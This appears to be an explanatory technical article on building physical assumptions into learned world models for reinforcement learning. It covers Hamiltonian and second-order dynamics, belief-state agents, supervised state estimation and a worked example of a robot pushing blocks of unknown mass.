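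A computer has to replace continuous motion with discrete steps, which can break both guarantees. For the spring with m = k = 1 and a time step of 0.1, the simplest rule is

q′ = q + 0.1p

p′ = p − 0.1q

This multiplies the energy by 1.01 at every step, so after 100 steps the energy is 2.7 times its starting value. If the computer instead updates p first and then uses the new p to update q, a spring that starts at q = 1 and p = 0 keeps its energy within about 5% of the starting value indefinitely. This update rule preserves area, and rules that do so are called symplectic.

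### Friction, control and contact

Robots rarely work in systems that conserve energy. To include drag and a motor, a designer can add two terms to the second of Hamilton's equations:

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − βv + g(q)u

Here v is the velocity, β the strength of the drag, u the control input, and g(q) the force per unit of input at position q. Repeating the derivation gives

dH/dt = −βv² + v · g(q)u

The first term is the energy lost to drag, and the second is the power the motor supplies. If the network cannot output a negative β, the learned energy cannot rise without a control input. This guarantee is weaker than conservation, but it fits many more systems. Some designers also add an unrestricted neural network to correct the equations, but that network can add or remove energy anywhere, so neither guarantee holds.

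Contact is harder to model. A ball that hits the floor at 1 metre per second and leaves at 0.8 reverses direction within milliseconds and loses 36% of its kinetic energy. To reverse the ball that quickly, the energy function must rise almost vertically at the floor, which is hard for a smooth network to learn. *Physically Native World Models* (Cui and Ma, 2026) argues for Hamiltonian latent dynamics with control, dissipation and learned corrections, but lists friction, contact and deformable objects as unsolved practical problems.

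### Which built-in assumption accounts for the gains

Early Hamiltonian networks predicted simple mechanical systems much better than ordinary networks did, and many researchers attributed this to energy conservation. Gruver and colleagues tested that explanation by adding one assumption at a time to a neural ODE, a network that learns how fast each part of the state changes. They judged the models on rollouts 20 times longer than the training sequences.

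One study first added a penalty for breaking the area-preserving structure, which in the systems studied is equivalent to motion that follows from some energy function. The penalty barely helped at any strength, and in some systems the models that matched the structure most closely made worse predictions.

They then required position to change at the rate given by velocity, so the network only had to learn acceleration. Suppose a cart moves at 0.5 metres per second and the network predicts an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. After 0.1 seconds, the velocity is 0.7 metres per second and the cart has moved 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.06 metres. The network doesn't predict position separately, so the position can't contradict the velocity.

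This second-order structure, as Gruver and colleagues call it, accounted for most of the Hamiltonian networks' advantage. Some advantage remained for pendulums described by joint angles, where the formula for energy is much simpler than the formula for acceleration, but none remained for pendulums made of springs and described by ordinary coordinates. The overall pattern had two exceptions, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, on which the plain network did best.

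The second-order structure also holds with friction and motors. On pendulums with drag, a network with only this constraint nearly matched a Hamiltonian network with added terms for drag and control. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in reinforcement learning, the Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain ones on every robot tested, and the second-order networks did best.

These networks received positions and velocities directly, so the results don't show whether an encoder could extract such quantities from images. The rollout tests of latent world models suggest that velocity would be harder to extract than position.

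### Hamiltonian latent world models

In a latent world model, the encoder chooses what q and p mean, which makes the conservation guarantee harder to interpret. Suppose an object of mass 1 glides to rest under drag, so that dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −βv. Its kinetic energy falls toward zero. But an encoder could store

q = x + v/β

p = ln v

The first quantity, q, is the place where the object will come to rest, and it never changes. The second falls at the constant rate β. Together they satisfy Hamilton's equations exactly, with H = βq, so this latent state has a conserved "energy" that is unrelated to physical energy.

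Conservation doesn't prevent collapse either, since a latent state that never changes conserves everything.

*LeHami* (2026) compares symplectic latent dynamics with the unstructured dynamics of LeWorldModel. LeHami's rollouts stay on surfaces of constant learned energy, while LeWorldModel's drift across levels of physical energy. The paper acknowledges that its drift measurements use the model's own coordinates and so alone can't show that the model preserves a physical quantity. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (2026) adds control and dissipation to a Hamiltonian core. It presents the core as a useful assumption, not a requirement for accurate prediction.

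*HaM-World* provides more detailed evidence on control. Its latent state has three parts: q, p, and a context vector c for information that need not follow an energy function. An ordinary network proposes changes Δq and Δp, and the model mixes them with the Hamiltonian ones:

q′ = q + (1 − α)Δq + α ∂H/∂p

p′ = p + (1 − α)Δp − α ∂H/∂q + Ga

where a is the action, G is a learned matrix and α sets the weight of the Hamiltonian part. An extra loss penalises changes in the learned energy when the action is close to zero. A recurrent memory supplies information about earlier steps.

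On six simulated control tasks, the model's return averaged 91.9 over training, compared with 83.3 for TD-MPC2. The researchers then removed or changed parts of the model. The table shows final returns on two tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Cheetah Run | Finger Spin |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 184.4 | 254.0 |
| No division into q, p and c, and no energy-related losses | 169.8 | 247.7 |
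| Strict Hamiltonian update (α = 1) | 158.6 | 226.7 |
| No direct action term Ga | 153.6 | 219.3 |
| GRU as the memory | 121.1 | 235.6 |
| No memory | 59.2 | 34.0 |

Strict Hamiltonian dynamics did worse on average than no physical structure, which fits the MuJoCo results. The mild version did better than no structure, but the gap is about as large as the variation between runs on Cheetah Run and smaller than that variation on Finger Spin. Memory mattered far more than physical structure, which is a little surprising because the agent received state readings, not images. The size of the effect may partly reflect a network designed around having a memory.

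*HaM-World* also reports lower rollout errors than TD-MPC2 over three to seven steps, but this is weak evidence because each model's error is in the units of its own latent state. At 20 steps, *HaM-World* no longer had the lowest error on any of the four tasks measured.

### A latent state with explicit uncertainty

A designer can also constrain the form of the latent state and leave the dynamics free. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) splits a recurrent agent's state into a mean μ and an uncertainty Σ and gives both to the policy. (RWKV is a recurrent architecture with a fixed-size state.) The aim is for the agent to track how confident it should be as well as what the evidence suggests.

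In Xiao's test game, a hidden label is +1 or −1, and each observation is the label plus Gaussian noise. The noise level σ is also hidden and varies between games from 0.3 to 1.2. The reward is 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 0.05 for waiting for another observation. If σ is 0.3, a guess based on one observation is right more than 99.9% of the time, so waiting is wasteful. If σ is 1.2, the guess is right 80% of the time after one observation and 88% after two. The second observation raises the expected reward from guessing by about 0.17, well above the penalty for waiting. An agent that keeps only an average of its observations can't distinguish these cases.

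The agent with explicit uncertainty performed about the same as one with an ordinary recurrent summary, earning 0.919 on average compared with 0.924. When Xiao tested both on noisier games than they had trained on, they scored 0.650 and 0.643, respectively. Both differences are within the margin of error for three training runs.

The design also doesn't force Σ to measure uncertainty. Training on reward alone can put any useful number there, as it can in an unlabelled coordinate. Xiao bounds the loss of value by 2ε/(1 − γ)², but the bound assumes that the latent state already determines the belief to within ε, which nothing in the training ensures.

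### Training the state to follow Bayes' rule

Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, put a stronger requirement on the state. Their agent, the Wasserstein Belief Updater, learns in three alternating stages:

1. It learns a latent model of the environment from recorded observations and true states. The model contains probabilities for the next latent state and predictions of rewards and observations.
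2. It trains a network to update a probability distribution over latent states. The target is the result of Bayes' rule in the learned model.
3. It trains a policy on the parameters of that distribution. Policy training can't alter the belief update.

If the second stage worked perfectly, the belief would pass the averaging test by construction, at least under the learned model's probabilities. The network doesn't need backpropagation through time because it updates its belief one step at a time toward a known target.

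The guarantee compares the value of a policy in the real environment with its value in the learned model. Averaged over the histories that the policy produces, the two differ by at most L/(1 − γ). For rewards between −1 and 1,

L = L_R + L′_R + L_τ + γ/(1 − γ) · (L_P + L′_P + L_τ + L_O)

L_R, L_P and L_O are the model's errors in rewards, transitions and observations, and L_τ is the error of the belief update. L′_R and L′_P measure how much rewards and transitions differ between latent states drawn from the belief and the latent state that encodes the true state.

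If all six errors are 0.001, the bound is 0.39 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10, and about 40 at γ = 0.99, where the largest possible return is 100. As with the bound for approximate information states, the guarantee is weak for long horizons. But it uses average errors, which are easier to estimate than the largest error over all histories. A second theorem guarantees that similar latent beliefs have similar optimal values, but its bound is loose for histories that rarely occur.

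The theory assumes that the agent has access to the true state during training and that every episode eventually resets in a way the agent can observe. In practice, Avalos and colleagues train the belief update with the KL divergence instead of the theorem's Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence controls the Wasserstein distance only in the limit where the latent states become discrete.

The researchers compared the agent with a recurrent agent trained on reward and with DVRL, which learns beliefs without such guarantees. In a card game that requires the agent to name the suit it saw eight steps earlier, only the new agent showed it could remember. On a cart and pole with hidden velocities, the recurrent agent learned faster, but the new agent eventually caught up. The tests did not include camera images, which the researchers expect to need much more computation.

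### Supervising the state during training

Simulators know the true state, so a designer can use it as a training target and remove it when the agent is deployed. Lanier, Xu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict the state from a short sequence of images and a second to choose actions from that prediction. The loss is

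L = L_RL + λL_S

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_S is the error in the predicted state, and λ sets its weight. The policy always trains on predicted states, so it learns to cope with errors in them. If the agent later makes a mistake, an engineer can check whether the state estimate was wrong or the policy chose badly.

On most of the six control tasks, this agent learned faster than one trained only on reward. Training both networks together usually worked better than training either one first and then freezing it. On Mountain Car, however, the reward-only agent did about as well as one that received the true state, and the supervised agent did worse. Adding two unsupervised numbers to the predicted state improved the supervised agent's performance.

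Lanier and colleagues report an error of 0.20 for predicted states on the Cart Pole task with discrete actions, compared with 56 for the latent state of the reward-trained agent. They appear to have compared that latent state with the true state directly, without fitting a probe. An unsupervised encoder can store the same information in other coordinates, so one would expect a large error even if no information were missing. The 0.20 is good evidence that supervision worked, but the 56 is weak evidence of what the other agent had learned.

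Predicting a single state also fails when the observations fit several possible states, as with the ball behind the screen. A target that describes the whole belief would avoid this problem. Xiao tried such targets in the guessing game, but the agent's score on noisier games fell from 0.650 to 0.634, perhaps because the agent had overfit to the training noise. And as PokeWorld showed, a model can make a hidden quantity readable without using it in its forecasts.

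### Giving a small object more weight

When five world models of Pong failed the frozen-model test, one visible problem was that the ball disappeared or moved wrongly. Lu and colleagues therefore added a loss on the ball alone:

L_ball = Σ m(x − x̂)² / Σ m

Here x is a pixel value in the real image and x̂ is the model's prediction of it. The mask m is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere, and a separate image-segmentation model supplies it during training. Dividing by the size of the mask gives a small ball the same weight as a large one.

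They trained each model with and without this loss on the same 100,000 steps of recorded play. They then froze the models and trained new policies on the images the models generated. The table shows returns in the real game, averaged over three training runs of each world model.

| Model | Without the ball loss | With the ball loss |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
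| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Four of the five models improved, by 5.8 to 12.0 points, but all remained far from the maximum of 21. The gains may be slightly overstated, since Lu and colleagues chose the weight of the loss for each model based on its score on this same test. STORM's main fault was that the game often failed to respond to actions, which a sharper picture of the ball can't fix.

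The formula guarantees little. It doesn't apply outside the mask, so if a model draws a second, false ball there, only the ordinary image loss penalizes the error. The method also needs a person to name the important object, and it doesn't work for quantities that occupy no pixels, such as mass.

Some useful constraints require no physical assumptions or knowledge of the task. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, hid random parts of each training image from a model like PlaNet and trained it to reconstruct only the visible parts. Because the current image contained less information, the model had to rely more on its forecast from earlier steps. Planning improved on three of four control tasks and stayed about the same on the fourth.

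### Orbits without a force law

Two studies of planetary motion test whether a network that learns to predict accurately also learns the underlying physics. Both use transformers that predict sequences but take no actions and receive no rewards, so the results apply to reinforcement learning agents only by analogy.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that was trained on simulated planets orbiting a sun and predicted their paths accurately. The researchers then tested whether the model relied on the quantities in Newton's laws, such as relative velocity and mass, when it extrapolated on new tasks. It mostly did not, and the force law they recovered from it made no physical sense.

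A simple case shows how this can happen. If a planet on a circular orbit turns by the same angle θ at every step, its position x, measured from the sun, obeys

xₜ₊₁ = 2 cos θ · xₜ − xₜ₋₁

A model can estimate cos θ from earlier positions and predict the orbit perfectly. The rule is the same whether the sun's pull weakens with distance, like gravity, or grows with distance, like a spring's. Training a model to predict one orbit therefore does not favor the right law over the wrong one.

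*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to three missing assumptions. Spatial smoothness means that nearby positions should have similar codes. The original transformer treated positions as separate symbols, like words, and a linear probe did poorly at recovering the map of space from its codes. Spatial stability means that small errors in position shouldn't build up as the model uses its own predictions as input. Temporal locality means that the next position depends only on the recent past.

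The length of history available to the transformer determined which description it learned. With a long history, it can fit the shape of the orbit, as Kepler did. It takes three positions to fix an ellipse around a sun whose place is known, so a model that receives only the last two can't do this by geometry alone. It has to compute something like

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + h² · acceleration

where h is the time step, and the acceleration depends on the force. This is close to the second-order structure that helped in the pendulum experiments. In both cases, a general assumption about how motion works did much of the job, without anyone supplying the force law.

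Temporal locality would be a poor constraint for many reinforcement learning agents, though. An agent that has to remember a coloured light until it reaches a door needs information from the distant past. A designer could apply the assumption to position and velocity and leave the rest of the latent state free to store older information.

### The dispute over built-in physics

Critics of built-in physics can object that the physics is sometimes wrong for the task, as in the MuJoCo experiments. They can also argue that constraints limit a system's potential. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), holds that the diversity of training data limits how well a system can generalise in the physical world, and that a model's structure affects only how efficiently it approaches that limit. On this view, internet video already contains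 evidence of how objects persist, collide and deform, and the main task is to extract it. Lu and colleagues partly agree, even though they proposed the ball loss. They cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in favour of general methods that exploit more computation, and hope that later systems will find the important objects without human help.

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, reply that more observation may not answer an agent's questions, because different physical systems can look the same until something acts on them. In one of their simulations, a robot arm pushes a free-standing wall along the same path each time, and the wall slides or topples depending on the contact height and the floor's friction. Thorpe and colleagues tested language models that accept images, video generators, and a latent model that predicts the effects of actions. All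 three often gave plausible answers that ignored the hidden property. They conclude that a world model should contain the simplest set of physical variables and rules that can answer the question.

Their argument is convincing about data but less so about equations. If two blocks look identical and differ only in mass, video of them at rest can't show which is heavier. Newton's second law can't either, because it relates force, mass and acceleration without giving the value of any of them. Either way, the agent has to push the blocks and measure the result. With enough of these measurements, an unconstrained network could in principle learn the relation.

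The better argument for constraints is that a network given a correct rule doesn't need examples to learn it. This matters because, as Cui and Ma note, robot data are expensive to collect and exploration can be unsafe. The argument is compatible with the Shanghai team's claim, which allows that structure affects efficiency. The two sides disagree mainly about how much diverse data robots will have, which the small experiments above can't settle.

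Constraints also differ in how likely they are to be wrong. Velocity is the rate of change of position for a pendulum, a walking robot and a sliding block. Mechanical energy, however, is not conserved for a walking robot or a block sliding with friction. A designer who doubts a constraint can make it a penalty instead of a fixed rule, so that the model can violate it when it doesn't fit the data, but then the constraint is no longer guaranteed to hold.

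### A robot that pushes objects of unknown mass

Suppose a robot has to push blocks across a table so that each one stops on a mark. The blocks look alike but differ in mass, and the robot has a camera and a force sensor. While it pushes with force F, a block of mass m accelerates at

a = F/m − μg

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. After release, the block slows at the rate μg, whatever its mass. The glide therefore reveals friction, and the push, combined with the force reading, reveals mass. If a push of 3 newtons accelerates the block at 1 metre per second squared, and the block then slows at 2, its mass is 3/(1 + 2) = 1 kilogram.

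This suggests a latent state with named coordinates for position, velocity, friction and mass, plus an unconstrained vector for everything else. A fixed rule should update the position from the velocity. A strict Hamiltonian model would be a poor choice because friction removes all the block's energy in every trial. The model can start from the equation for acceleration and use a small network to correct for uneven surfaces and off-centre pushes.

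Mass needs an uncertainty as well as an estimate. Let the robot start with an estimate of 2 kilograms and a standard deviation of 1, and let the measurement of 1 kilogram have a standard deviation of 0.5. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

(1 × 2 + 4 × 1) / (1 + 4) = 1.2 kilograms

with a standard deviation of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

Suppose the block should glide 0.25 metres after release. The glide distance is v²/(2μg), so the block needs a release speed of 1 metre per second. If the robot pushes for half a second, the acceleration has to be 2 metres per second squared, and a block of 1.2 kilograms needs a force of 1.2 × (2 + 2) = 4.8 newtons. But after the same push, a block of 0.8 kilograms would glide a full metre, and one of 1.6 kilograms only about 6 centimetres. Both masses are within one standard deviation of the estimate. A robot that represents its uncertainty can determine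 that it should give the block another short test push first.

The designer can train this agent in a simulator with many masses and levels of friction, and use the true values as targets. The policy should train on the estimates rather than the true values, as in the work of Lanier and colleagues. The loss should also include the measured effect of each push, so that the agent has to use the mass in its forecasts. Extra weight on the block's pixels would help only if the block is so small that errors in predicting it barely affect the image loss.

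The equation for acceleration holds only if the block slides. When a robot pushes slowly at height h on a block of width w, the block tips before it slides if h is greater than w/(2μ). Mass doesn't appear in this condition, so an accurate estimate of mass doesn't help predict tipping. With the friction above, μ is about 0.2, and a block 10 centimetres wide would tip if the robot pushed it more than about 25 centimetres above the table. The designer can forbid such pushes or add height and orientation to the state.

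To check whether the constraints help, the designer should train a second agent with the same sensors, data and targets but unconstrained dynamics. Both agents should then push blocks with masses and friction outside the training range, including some blocks that tip. If the unconstrained agent stops the blocks closer to the mark, the designer should remove the equation for acceleration first, because its assumptions are the strongest.
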